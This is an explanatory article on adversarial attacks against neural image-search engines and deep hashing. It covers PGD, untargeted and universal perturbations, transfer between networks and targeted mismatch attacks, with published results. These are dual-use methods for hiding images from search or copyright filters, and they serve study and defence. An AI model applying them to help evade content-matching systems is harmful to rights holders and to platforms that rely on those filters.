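# Adversarial attacks on content-based image retrieval and deep hashing

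## How image search ranks pictures and where it can be attacked

Content-based image retrieval takes a picture as the query and ranks the pictures in a database by visual similarity to it. Online shops use it to find a product from a customer's photograph, and copyright holders use it to find copies of their images. A neural network turns every picture into a descriptor (also called an embedding), which is a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The search engine then returns the database pictures whose descriptors are closest to the query's. A database picture considered as a possible result is called a candidate.

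An adversarial attack on an image search engine is a deliberate change to a picture that alters its descriptor and therefore the search results. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the results to be wrong, while in a targeted attack, the attacker wants specific results. Researchers first studied such changes on image classifiers, which are networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and began studying them on neural retrieval systems in about 2018.

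### From pixels to a ranked list

Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) describe a typical image search engine in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*. The engine first resizes the picture so that its longer side has a set number of pixels, for instance 1,024. A convolutional network then slides small learned filters across the picture, layer after layer, and outputs a stack of grids called feature maps. Each map has high values where the picture contains the pattern that map detects, perhaps a pointed arch. The engine leaves out the final layers that a classifier would need, so it can process a picture of any size, and a bigger picture produces bigger maps.

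Grids of varying size are awkward to compare, so global pooling reduces each one to a single number. Max pooling keeps the largest value and average pooling takes the mean. Radenović, Tolias and Chum (2017), in *Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation*, proposed a generalised mean that covers both:

$$f_k = \left(\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} x^{p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of values in grid $k$, and $p$ is a number that the network can learn. Setting $p = 1$ gives the average, and as $p$ grows the result approaches the maximum. A grid with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 pools to 1 under the average, to 4 under the maximum and to about 2.5 with $p = 3$. On Oxford5k, a standard test set of about 5,000 photographs built around Oxford landmarks, the learned version scored 67.7 out of 100, against 62.2 for max pooling and 61.2 for average pooling. (The score is mean average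 precision, explained further down.)

The engine then divides the pooled vector by its length, so that every descriptor has length 1. Some engines also whiten the descriptor and then normalise it again. Whitening is a linear transformation that reduces the weight of components that tend to rise and fall together, so that one visual feature does not count twice. Radenović and colleagues found that whitening learned from matching pairs of photographs raised one network's score on Oxford5k from 82.0 to 85.9, but an older method that does not use the pairs sometimes made results worse.

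Finally, the system compares the query's descriptor with every descriptor in the database and sorts the results. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so ranking by smallest distance gives the same order as ranking by largest cosine.

The networks have changed a great deal since 2017, but this last step has hardly changed. In *ILIAS*, Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) searched for 1,000 particular objects among some 100 million unrelated photographs. Standard ten-year-old models scored 1.3% and the best model scored 31.3%. The best were vision-language models, which, like CLIP, learn from pictures paired with text, but the engine still ranked their descriptors by cosine similarity. The best results came from adding a second pass that re-ranks the top of the list by comparing local details.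 *Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval* (2026) instead uses a multimodal language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, to estimate the similarity of two images. A second pass helps against only some attacks, because it can push a planted picture back down the list but cannot recover a relevant one that never reached the shortlist.

### A ranking on a circle

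Real descriptors have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show what an attack does. In this example, the query is on the unit circle at 0 degrees, and three database images A, B and C are at 10, 30 and 80 degrees.

| Image | Angle | Cosine, query at 0° | Cosine, query at 50° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10° | 0.985 | 0.766 |
| B | 30° | 0.866 | 0.940 |
| C | 80° | 0.174 | 0.866 |

The engine returns A, B, C. If an attacker alters the query picture so that its descriptor turns to 50 degrees, the order becomes B, C, A. The best match drops to last place even though the database is unchanged. B overtakes A when the query passes 20 degrees, the midpoint between them, and C overtakes A at 45. The attacker could instead alter picture C. If its descriptor moves from 80 degrees to 5, C comes first for the original query.

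### How a network learns distances

Distances between descriptors are only useful if similar pictures end up close together, and metric learning is the training that brings this about. A common recipe is the triplet loss, which *FaceNet* (2015) used to train 128-number descriptors of faces. Each training example consists of a query $q$, a matching picture $c_p$ and a non-matching picture $c_n$. With $d$ for the distance between descriptors, the loss is

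$$L = \max\big(0,\ \beta + d(q, c_p) - d(q, c_n)\big)$$

The margin $\beta$ is a small constant. With $\beta$ set to 0.2, a match at distance 0.5 and a non-match at 0.6 give a loss of 0.1. Training then moves the match closer and the non-match farther away until the gap between them reaches 0.2. Other losses also work, and Radenović and colleagues got better results with a contrastive loss, which takes pictures in pairs.

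Deep hashing replaces the long descriptor with a short binary code, such as 64 bits instead of 2,048 decimal numbers. The engine then ranks pictures by Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two codes differ, which is very quick to compute.

### How an attacker finds the change

The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at 100 has to stay between 92 and 108. Within those limits the attacker looks for the combination of pixel changes that does the most damage, and the usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first writes down a loss $L$ that is low when the attack succeeds, and then:

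1. starts from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget;
2. runs the picture through the network and computes the gradient of $L$ for every pixel, which shows whether raising that pixel would raise or lower the loss;
3. moves every pixel by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss;
4. clips any pixel that has left the budget or the valid range back to the nearest allowed value;
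5. repeats from step 2, often for dozens of rounds.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the clipping,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big)$$

With a step of 2, the pixel at 100 can reach 92 in four rounds, and a fifth step in the same direction has no effect. The update formula for attacks on classifiers usually has a plus sign, as in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), because the attacker raises the loss for the correct class.

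The older fast gradient sign method takes a single large step. It takes little compute, but it makes networks look safer than they are, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts. PGD's reputation comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues argued that PGD runs from many random starting points end at similarly high losses, so PGD probably comes close to the worst that any gradient-based attack can do. This evidence is experimental and doesn't guarantee robustness, so a model that withstands PGD may still be fooled by an attack that does not follow gradients, or by one with a better-chosen loss.

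### What the attacker can touch, and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a shopping site to distinguish two kinds of attack. A seller can perturb a photograph of their own product so that it climbs in the results, which is a candidate attack. A dishonest advertising company that sits between the customer and the site can mount a query attack by perturbing the customer's photograph before it reaches the site. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) describes attacks that poison a deep hashing model's training data, which does the damage before anyone searches.

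The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as their access to the system. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model and can compute gradients directly. In the black-box setting, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. They can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model of their own and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the hidden model. If they can see outputs, they can also send many queries and learn from the result lists. Many cases fall between these two settings. For example, Tolias and colleagues assume that the attacker has the convolutional network but may not know the pooling, the resolution or the whitening.

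The attacker is sometimes a person protecting their own privacy. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?*, point out that the search engine itself can be the threat. Their example is "cybercasing", in which burglars search shared photographs for people who own valuable things and are away on vacation. Someone who perturbs holiday pictures before posting them uses the same technique as a pirate who hides a copied image from a copyright filter. Tolias and colleagues likewise describe a person who wants to know whether a private photograph is in an index without giving it to the search company.

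### Why attacks on classifiers do not simply carry over

An attack on a classifier aims to push the picture over the boundary into another class. Retrieval has no such boundary, and Liu and colleagues stress that an engine must handle arbitrary queries against an open-ended database. The attacker therefore has to choose which way to move the descriptor, for example away from where it started or towards another picture.

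The output is also harder to work with. A rank is a whole number, and it stays put under most small changes, so it has no useful gradient. Suppose that in the circle example the owner of picture C wants it to come first. Moving C from 80 degrees to 60 leaves it third, and an attacker who watched only the rank would conclude that nothing had happened. Zhou and colleagues replace the rank with a sum of triplet-style terms, one for each rival $x$ and each query $q$:

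$$L = \sum_{q}\sum_{x} \max\big(0,\ d(q, \tilde{c}) - d(q, x)\big)$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the perturbed candidate. For C this sum falls from 1.88 to 1.31 on the same move, so PGD has a slope to follow long before the rank changes.

An attack's success also depends on which other pictures are in the database. If the database holds only A and C, turning the query to 40 degrees leaves their order unchanged. If it also holds B, the same query ranks B ahead of A. A classifier's output for a given picture, by contrast, does not depend on what other pictures are stored.

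Classifiers commonly shrink every input to the same small square, but retrieval engines work at various, often high, resolutions, which an outside attacker may not know. This matters because perturbations tend to be in fine detail, which shrinking an image disturbs first. Tolias and colleagues found that two implementations of the same standard resizing method gave different descriptors for the same image. They added a slight blur to the optimisation so that the attack would rely less on fine detail.

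### Keeping score

Mean average precision (mAP) scores a whole ranked list. In the results for one query, each relevant picture has a precision, which is the share of the list down to that picture that is relevant. The average of these shares is the query's average precision, and the mean over all queries is the mAP. If a query has two relevant pictures, ranked first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. If an attack pushes them to fourth and tenth place, the shares are 1/4 and 2/10, and the average precision falls to 0.23. Large tests often cut the list short. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, for example, count any relevant picture outside the top 1,000 as not found.

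Recall@K, a cruder measure, is the share of queries with at least one correct picture in the top K. In the example above, the attack turns the query from a hit into a miss at K = 1 but changes nothing at K = 10, so the choice of K can make an attack look severe or harmless.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. That goal differs between papers. It may be to keep every relevant picture out of the top ten results, or to get one chosen product into the top five. Two success rates are comparable only if the goal, the budget and the database are the same.

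### The first attacks, on hand-made features

Attacks on image search are older than neural descriptors. Around 2010, many engines relied on SIFT, a hand-designed method. SIFT finds keypoints, which are spots such as corners and blobs that stand out from their surroundings at some scale. It gives each keypoint an orientation and summarises the area around it in a grid of small histograms of brightness gradients, as Doërr explains in *Content Fingerprinting and Security*. Two pictures match if enough of these summaries match.

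Engineers had thoroughly tested image retrieval systems against cropping, rotation and compression. In a 2010 position paper, *Challenging the Security of Content Based Image Retrieval Systems*, Thanh-Toan Do, Ewa Kijak, Teddy Furon and Laurent Amsaleg instead asked what a pirate could do after studying how the system works. They wrote that it was too early for definitive conclusions, but a report version, *Challenging the Security of CBIR Systems*, said that attacks could make systems useless in practice.

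In 2009 Hsu, Lu and Pei showed how to erase keypoints by adding small patches that flatten them out. This was the best-known attack of the time, but it did not work when Do, Kijak and colleagues tested it in *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT* (2010), using an engine with 100,000 Flickr photographs. They attacked 1,000 of the pictures at seven strengths, and the engine found the original every time. At the highest strength the attack removed 871 of an average picture's 1,034 keypoints, but the patches created 605 new ones. These lay so close to the old ones that their summaries still matched.

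In *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems*, also from 2010, the same four researchers removed keypoints and forged misleading new ones at the same time. This did hide pictures from a search over 100,000 images. Two further attacks followed in 2012, tested at the same scale. *Enlarging hacker's toolbox* left the keypoints in place but changed their orientations, which scrambles the summaries. Doërr notes that a quarter turn does the most harm. *Security-Oriented Picture-In-Picture Visual Modifications* inserted one picture into another to mislead the engine. Doërr describes the aim as steering the system towards an intended item, much like today's targeted attacks.

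Work on attacking SIFT continued after neural descriptors came into use. *Fooling Image Search Engine*, a 2018 talk at DEF CON China, presented ways to evade image search engines by removing and injecting keypoints. All these attacks required patient work on one component of SIFT at a time. A white-box attacker can skip most of that work with a neural descriptor, because they can compute gradients from the descriptor back to the pixels.

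## Queries changed so that the right images disappear

An untargeted attacker has the query but usually doesn't know which database pictures are relevant, and may never have seen the database. Relevant pictures lie close to the query's original descriptor, so moving the descriptor far from where it started should also move it away from them. Most untargeted attacks on real-valued descriptors follow this reasoning. Hash codes need different losses because they change a whole bit at a time.

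### A loss that starts flat

Write $h(x)$ for the length-1 descriptor of a picture $x$, and $x_0$ for the original query. Tolias and colleagues give the untargeted loss as

$$L(x) = h(x)^\top h(x_0) + \lambda \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$$

The attacker tries to minimise $h(x)^\top h(x_0)$, the cosine of the angle between the new descriptor and the old one. The other term penalises changes to the pixels, with weight $\lambda$. An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget can leave that term out and clip the pixels instead.

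Starting PGD from the original picture does not work with this loss. The cosine there is 1, its highest possible value, and a smooth function is flat at its peak. The algebra is short. Every descriptor has length 1, so $h(x)^\top h(x) = 1$ for every picture, and differentiating both sides gives

$$2\,J(x)^\top h(x) = 0$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the descriptor with respect to the pixels. At $x = x_0$, the vector $J(x_0)^\top h(x_0)$ is exactly the gradient of the cosine term, so that gradient is zero. The pixel penalty is flat there too. PGD has no direction to follow, apart from whatever rounding errors supply. Replacing the cosine with squared Euclidean distance does not help, because that distance is zero at the original picture and therefore at its minimum.

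In the circle example, the slope of the cosine at angle $\theta$ is $-\sin\theta$. Its size is 0 at 0 degrees, 0.017 at 1 degree and 0.5 at 30 degrees. Since PGD's steps have a fixed size, even the small slope at 1 degree is enough for a full step. A little random noise before the first step therefore lets the attack start, because it moves the query away from 0 degrees, where the slope is zero.

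### The opposite direction

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, proposed the opposite-direction feature attack. With $f$ for the descriptor before normalisation, it minimises

$$J = \left\lVert \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert} + \frac{f(x_0)}{\lVert f(x_0)\rVert} \right\rVert^2 = 2 + 2\cos\theta$$

The loss reaches zero when the new descriptor points in the exact opposite direction from the old one. Every similarity would then change sign and the ranking would reverse, putting the best match last. The attack was run on ResNet-50, where it cannot get that far. The network's last layer before pooling sets negative values to zero, so two pooled descriptors are never more than 90 degrees apart. But the relevant pictures can drop out of the top results long before the ranking reverses.

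The right-hand side is the cosine loss with different constants, so its gradient is also zero at the start. Zheng and colleagues give a non-zero gradient for the first step because their formula treats the length of $f(x)$ as a constant. A step along that gradient shortens the vector instead of turning it, though the pixel changes also turn it slightly as a side effect, so later steps have a non-zero gradient.

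They tested the attack on person re-identification, the task of finding a given pedestrian in pictures from other cameras. Their test set, Market-1501, comes from six cameras on a university campus, and the people in the test pictures do not appear in the training pictures. For comparison, they ran three classifier attacks, which push a picture away from its predicted training class or towards the least likely one. The person in the query belongs to none of those classes, so the predicted class is a poor guide to where the relevant pictures are.

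With a budget of 16, the opposite-direction attack cut Recall@1 from 88.6% to under 1% and Recall@10 from 97.0% to 2.9%. The best classifier attack cut them to 4.9% and 14.3%. The opposite-direction attack had no advantage with a budget of 2, which allows only two or three steps, and no clear advantage on an ordinary classification task. Against a stronger re-identification model, it cut Recall@1 to 34.0%, only slightly lower than the 37.1% reached by the single-step fast gradient sign method. The journal version, *U-Turn* (2023), extended the tests to five datasets and to queries processed at several sizes.

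Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020) come close to testing the random start in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*. Their Self Metric Attack adds random noise to the picture and then pushes its descriptor away from that of the clean original. They compared it with the opposite-direction attack on Market-1501, using cosine similarity and a budget of 5. On a model trained with the triplet loss, the opposite-direction attack lowered mAP only from 67.2 to 63.0, while the Self Metric Attack lowered it to 0.05. The two losses have the same aim under cosine similarity, so the random start is the obvious explanation. It may not explain the whole difference, because Zheng and colleagues had got much better results from their own code, with mAP falling from 70.3 to 38.2 at a budget of 4. An implementation that follows their printed gradient would avoid the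 flat start, which might explain their better results.

*Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019) avoids the flat start in another way, by pushing the query's descriptor away from that of a different picture of the same person. Bouniot and colleagues point out that an attack that only pushes may move the descriptor into a region with no other pictures, and it then has to travel a long way before anything ranks above the true matches. Their Furthest-Negative Attack therefore also pulls the descriptor towards the most distant other person in the attacker's collection. On a model trained as a classifier, with descriptors compared by Euclidean distance, mAP fell from 76.0 to 2.3 under the Self Metric Attack and to 0.5 under the Furthest-Negative Attack, so the extra pictures helped the attacker little at this budget. Both attacks took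 less than a tenth of a second per query on one graphics card.

### PIRE and the life of a saved picture

Liu and colleagues had already used a random start in 2019, in their Perturbations for Image Retrieval Error (PIRE) attack. It maximises the squared distance between the image's old and new descriptors over a few hundred rounds, and needs no labels or other pictures. They tested it on landmark photographs, using ResNet-101 with the generalised-mean pooling described earlier. On Oxford5k, mAP for whole-image queries fell from 74.4 to 18.0 after 200 rounds and to 2.3 after 500.

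The PIRE experiments also tested Gaussian noise, which is random rather than aimed at the retrieval system, to see whether damaging the picture was enough to cause the same drop. Damage was measured with structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for an untouched copy. Noise that lowered SSIM to 0.65 reduced mAP only to 71.5, while PIRE's changes reduced mAP much further with an SSIM of 0.69, which suggests that the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

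However, an SSIM of 0.69 also means that people can see the change. The older SIFT attacks left pictures at about 0.94. The change is visible partly because of how images are saved. Ordinary image formats store whole numbers, so a change of a third of a level disappears when the attacker saves the picture. PIRE's first version multiplied the finished perturbation by ten to prevent this, and a refined version enlarges it only as much as necessary. Both versions enlarge the perturbation after clipping it, so the stated budget does not limit the final change. Bouniot and colleagues criticise PIRE for this lack of a size limit. Without one, its results are not comparable with those of an attack that stays within a budget of 5 or 16.

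Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when somebody edits the picture afterwards. These are their mAP figures for Oxford5k, with queries cropped to the building itself:

| Query | Unedited | Resized to 50% | Resized to 80% | Resized to 200% | Cropped to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.4 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 62.0 | 76.0 |
| PIRE, 500 rounds | 3.9 | 55.9 | 41.4 | 12.1 | 27.3 |

Shrinking the picture to half size removes most of the attack's effect. Enlarging it removes much less of it, because the perturbed pixels are still there with new ones between them.

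When people perturb their own photographs for privacy, the perturbed copies may also end up in the database. Liu and colleagues simulated this for two queries by perturbing all the relevant database pictures as well as the query. For a query showing Christ Church in Oxford, average precision fell from 93.9 to 2.8 when only the query was perturbed. It recovered to 34.5 when the relevant pictures were perturbed the same way, presumably because the perturbations moved similar pictures in similar directions. It recovered only to 22.4 when the query had 500 rounds of perturbation and the database pictures had 200. This suggests that users would do better to vary their settings, although two queries are very few.

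### A network that makes the perturbations

PIRE runs a new optimisation for every picture. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead trained a generator, a network that takes in a picture and outputs a perturbation for it in one pass. They call the method UAA-GAN. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a second network, the discriminator, trained together. The discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones.

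The generator's loss has three parts. One penalises differences from the original picture, one penalises pictures that the discriminator recognises as altered, and one moves the descriptor:

$$L_{\text{metric}} = \max\big(0,\ d(x, x') + m - d(x, \tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the perturbed query, $x'$ is the most distant of the original's true neighbours in the training batch, and $m$ is a margin. The loss is zero once the perturbed query is at least $m$ farther from the original than that neighbour is, so it doesn't reward the generator for moving the query further and making the picture worse. Training the generator requires white-box access to the target network or a surrogate, because it uses gradient descent on a loss that passes through that network, although Zhao and colleagues write that the network could remain a black box.

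With 1,691 unlabelled landmark photographs for training, UAA-GAN cut ResNet-101's mAP on Oxford5k from 86.2 to 13.7. A generator trained on 2,000 general photographs did almost as well, cutting it to 15.9, so the attacker does not need pictures of buildings. The perturbation budget was large, at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels out of 255. Gaussian noise of the same strength lowered mAP to 76.3. On Market-1501, the noise alone lowered a ResNet-50 model's mAP from 72.2 to 53.7, while UAA-GAN lowered it to 1.0.

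The discriminator did not make the attack stronger. On VGG-16, an older and simpler network, mAP fell to 9.3 with the discriminator and to 9.1 without it. With the discriminator, however, the generator hides its changes in textured or prominent areas and mostly avoids the sky.

### One perturbation for every picture

A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that the attacker adds to any picture. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) computed such patterns for image search in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*. Once the pattern exists, the attacker can perturb a new query with one addition and no access to the model, but cannot adapt the pattern to the picture.

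Li and colleagues trained their patterns on 1,691 landmark photographs without using human labels. They clustered pictures by descriptor to approximate relevance, then compared three loss functions.

The label-wise loss is a classifier attack. It trains a classifier to predict the cluster $t$ of a picture and minimises

$$L = \max\big(0,\ Z_t - \max_{i \neq t} Z_i\big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the classifier's score for cluster $i$ on the perturbed picture. The loss is zero as soon as some other cluster scores as high as the right one. A picture that has barely crossed into the next cluster satisfies it, and may still lie close to many relevant pictures.

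The pair-wise loss is the triplet loss turned upside down. With $\tilde{q}$ for the perturbed query, $c_p$ for a picture from its own cluster and $c_n$ for one from the farthest cluster,

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \beta + d(\tilde{q}, c_n) - d(\tilde{q}, c_p)\big)$$

If the match is at distance 0.5, the non-match is at 1.2 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.9. It reaches zero only when the non-match is closer than the match by at least 0.2.

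The list-wise loss looks at a whole ranking. It uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score from text search that gives more weight to the top of the list. If the picture in position $i$ has the rating $y_i$, then

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{2^{y_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

and NDCG divides this by the value for an ideal ordering. A picture with a rating of 3 contributes 7 in first place but only 3.5 in third. Between places 101 and 103 the difference is less than 0.01. Li and colleagues take the correct order reversed as their ideal. Since NDCG, like rank itself, has no useful gradient, they work through pairs of pictures and calculate how much the score would change if the two swapped places. They use that number to weight the gradient of the two distances, so most of the effort goes into the swaps that matter.

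They tested the patterns on six descriptors, which combine three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101) with two kinds of pooling (maximum and generalised mean). The test sets were Oxford5k, Paris6k (a similar collection of Paris landmarks) and revised versions of both. To summarise so many results they defined the dropping rate, which is the share of the original score that the attack removes:

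$$\text{DR} = \frac{M(\text{original}) - M(\text{perturbed})}{M(\text{original})}$$

$M$ can be any retrieval score. The table gives mAP and the share of relevant pictures in the top ten, each averaged over all the test sets.

| Descriptor | Label-wise | Pair-wise | List-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, maximum | 15.5% | 44.4% | 48.3% |
| AlexNet, generalised mean | 43.5% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| VGG-16, maximum | 61.8% | 66.9% | 68.0% |
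| VGG-16, generalised mean | 57.6% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-101, maximum | 31.3% | 59.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-101, generalised mean | 23.8% | 66.7% | 68.5% |

Attacking the ranking instead of a class label has the largest advantage on ResNet-101 with generalised-mean pooling, at 68.5% against 23.8%. Almost all of that gain comes from using a pair-wise loss, and the more complex list-wise loss adds less than two percentage points. On VGG-16, the classifier attack is nearly as effective as the others.

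The size of the training pictures mattered as much as the loss. Because search engines use different resolutions, Li and colleagues resized each training picture at random and stretched the pattern to fit. On AlexNet with generalised-mean pooling, a pattern trained at a fixed 362 by 362 pixels had a dropping rate of 16.9%. With random sizes between 256 and 1,024 pixels, the rate rose to 56.9%. Training at a fixed 1,024 gave only 24.7%, so larger pictures alone explain little of the gain. The range of sizes also mattered, since random sizes between 768 and 1,024 gave 39.2%.

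### What a dropping rate leaves out

A dropping rate allows averaging over easy and hard test sets, but it does not show how good the search results still are. On Oxford5k, the list-wise attack reduced mAP from 57.1 to 27.9 for AlexNet with maximum pooling, and from 85.2 to 41.9 for VGG-16 with the generalised mean. The dropping rate is 51% in both cases, but the attacked VGG-16 engine still scores about 50% higher than the attacked AlexNet one. Relevant images can also remain in the top results when the dropping rate is high. ResNet-101 has the highest mean rate in the table, but on the medium-difficulty version of the revised Paris set, about three of its top ten results were still relevant, down from nearly ten.

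Because the dropping rate is an average, a rate of 50% could mean that every query loses half its score, or that half the queries fail completely and the rest are fine. The difference matters to someone who wants to hide one particular photograph. The rate also doesn't measure how visible the change is, and Li and colleagues do not give their perturbation budget as a number. As a control, they tested a pattern computed on a network with random, untrained weights. Its dropping rate was only 5.5% on AlexNet and 1.7% on VGG-16, so an arbitrary pattern of that kind does little harm.

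### From one network to another

Li and colleagues also added each list-wise pattern to queries for the other five descriptors. This table shows the mean dropping rates in per cent. Each row is the descriptor the attacker used, and each column is the descriptor under attack. "Max" and "GeM" stand for maximum and generalised-mean pooling.

| Made on | AlexNet max | AlexNet GeM | VGG max | VGG GeM | ResNet max | ResNet GeM |
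|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet max | 48 | 35 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| AlexNet GeM | 38 | 57 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| VGG max | 15 | 15 | 68 | 60 | 18 | 19 |
| VGG GeM | 16 | 16 | 66 | 64 | 18 | 20 |
| ResNet max | 16 | 16 | 24 | 20 | 63 | 58 |
| ResNet GeM | 14 | 14 | 24 | 22 | 68 | 68 |

Changing the pooling makes little difference if the backbone, meaning the convolutional network underneath, stays the same. On VGG and ResNet, patterns that cross from one kind of pooling to the other still remove 58% to 68% of the score. The pattern made on ResNet with the generalised mean even does better against ResNet with maximum pooling than the pattern made for it. This makes sense, because the perturbation does its work in the feature maps, and pooling only summarises them afterwards. Between backbones the rates fall to between 8% and 24%. An attacker therefore gains far more from knowing the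 network than from knowing how the engine pools its output. (An attacker who can see a hidden engine's result lists can also train an imitation of it, as Li and colleagues did in a separate experiment.)

Some retrieval attacks transfer well between networks. On Paris6k, a UAA-GAN generator trained against VGG-16 reduced ResNet-101's mAP by 60%, from 90.7 to 36.2, and one trained against ResNet-101 reduced VGG-16's by 50%. In a re-identification test, Zheng and colleagues made opposite-direction queries on ResNet-50 that cut the mAP of DenseNet-121, a different design, from 73.4 to 7.9. Both attacks fit the perturbation to each image, unlike a universal pattern, and both had large perturbation budgets. The two networks in the re-identification test had also learned the same task. PIRE queries made on VGG cut ResNet's mAP on Oxford5k from 74.4 to 2.9, but their SSIM was about 0.15 lower than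 that of queries made on ResNet, so part of the drop came from more visible damage to the images.

Later work on person re-identification trains attacks to transfer. *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack* (2019) trains a universal pattern directly against average precision and adds a "model-insensitive" term to the loss, so that the pattern depends less on the network used to produce it. *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) simulates transfer while training a generator. It makes a trial update to the generator, measures how well the updated version attacks when both the model and the dataset vary, and uses the result to correct the original generator.

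## Queries changed to retrieve a chosen image's results

In a targeted query attack, someone alters one image so that it retrieves another image's results. Suppose they want to search with a photograph of a tower but don't want to upload it. They upload a photograph of a flower instead, after changing its pixels so that the network computes almost the same descriptor as for the tower. The engine then returns pictures of the tower. Tolias and colleagues call this a targeted mismatch attack, and they call the tower the target image and the flower the carrier image.

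The attack was meant to protect privacy. According to Google's help page at the time, Google might store uploaded query pictures for seven days. The attack hides the photograph but not its subject, because if the photograph shows a tower, anyone at the search company who looks at the results will see towers.

*Three-in-One* (2024), a paper on hiding faces from image search, credits Tolias and colleagues with the first targeted attack on image retrieval, and a method called DHTA with the first on hash codes. Sabour, Cao and colleagues had already used the basic technique in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), where they perturbed pictures so that the activations inside a classifier matched those of an unrelated "guide" picture. They tested six networks on 100 pairs of pictures, with the perturbation limited to 10. Depending on the network, the perturbed picture had exactly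 the same three nearest neighbours as its guide in 71% to 91% of pairs. They had the complete network and knew how it would process the picture, whereas Tolias and colleagues designed their attack for search engines whose resizing and pooling were unknown.

### The loss

With $x_t$ for the target and $x_c$ for the carrier, the attacker minimises

$$L(x) = \ell(x, x_t) + \lambda \lVert x - x_c \rVert^2$$

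The first term measures how much the network's output for $x$ differs from its output for the tower. The second keeps $x$ close to the flower. The user wants a picture that looks nothing like the tower, but that is hard to write as a formula, so the second term uses similarity to the flower instead.

The optimisation starts from the flower and usually takes 100 rounds. Unlike untargeted attacks, it doesn't need a random start, because the flower's similarity to the tower is not at a peak. In the circle example, with the query at 0 degrees and the target at 80, the slope at the first step is $\sin 80° = 0.98$.

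The attack has no perturbation budget, only the weight $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the tower itself is a perfect solution, which would defeat the purpose of the attack. In practice, the optimisation produced pictures much closer to the flower than to the tower, so Tolias and colleagues used $\lambda = 0$ in most of their experiments. *FAIRP* (2026) uses a similar objective in a joint image-text embedding, a vector space that holds both pictures and sentences.

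### Three ways to match the tower

All three versions of $\ell$ require the engine's convolutional network. They differ in what else the attacker has to know.

The global descriptor version compares the final descriptors:

$$\ell_{\text{desc}} = 1 - h(x)^\top h(x_t)$$

This loss suits an attacker who knows the pooling method and the size at which the engine processes images. An attacker who can only narrow the pooling down to a few methods can average the loss over all of them.

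The activation tensor version compares the whole stack of feature maps before pooling. This stack, $g(x)$, has $d$ maps of $w$ by $h$ values each:

$$\ell_{\text{tens}} = \frac{\lVert g(x) - g(x_t) \rVert^2}{w \cdot h \cdot d}$$

If the tensors are identical, any pooling method gives identical descriptors, including methods that pool each region of the image separately. The images also match in engines that compare local features.

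The activation histogram version ignores where the values are. For each feature map $i$, it compares how many values fall into each of 21 bins between zero and the target's maximum:

$$\ell_{\text{hist}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \lVert u_i(x) - u_i(x_t) \rVert$$

Here $u_i$ is the histogram of map $i$. Each value counts partly towards several neighbouring bins, which gives the loss a usable gradient. This version can be used when the pooling method is unknown, as long as that method ignores position, as the maximum, the average and the generalised mean do.

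Suppose the target image has a 2×2 feature map with a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A map with the 4 in the bottom right has the same histogram, average and maximum, but its mean squared difference from the target's map is 8. A map of four 1s has the same average as the target's but a maximum of 1 instead of 4. An attack that matches only the average can therefore fail on an engine that uses the maximum.

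### How the tensor version can reveal the tower

Feature maps keep the rough layout of a picture, so an arch on the left produces high values on the left. To match the tensor, the attacker has to reproduce the tower's patterns in their original places. The optimisation tends to draw parts of the tower into the flower picture. Tolias and colleagues had to set $\lambda$ above zero to suppress these visible traces.

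Even if no trace is visible, the search company can run the uploaded picture through its own network and try to work backwards from the activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovered the colours and rough outlines of pictures from the higher layers of a network. Tolias and colleagues tried a different inversion method on their own pictures and recovered the tower's content from the tensor version, but not from the histogram or descriptor versions. The reconstruction was worse at picture sizes not used in the attack. They tried only one inversion method, so a better one might recover more.

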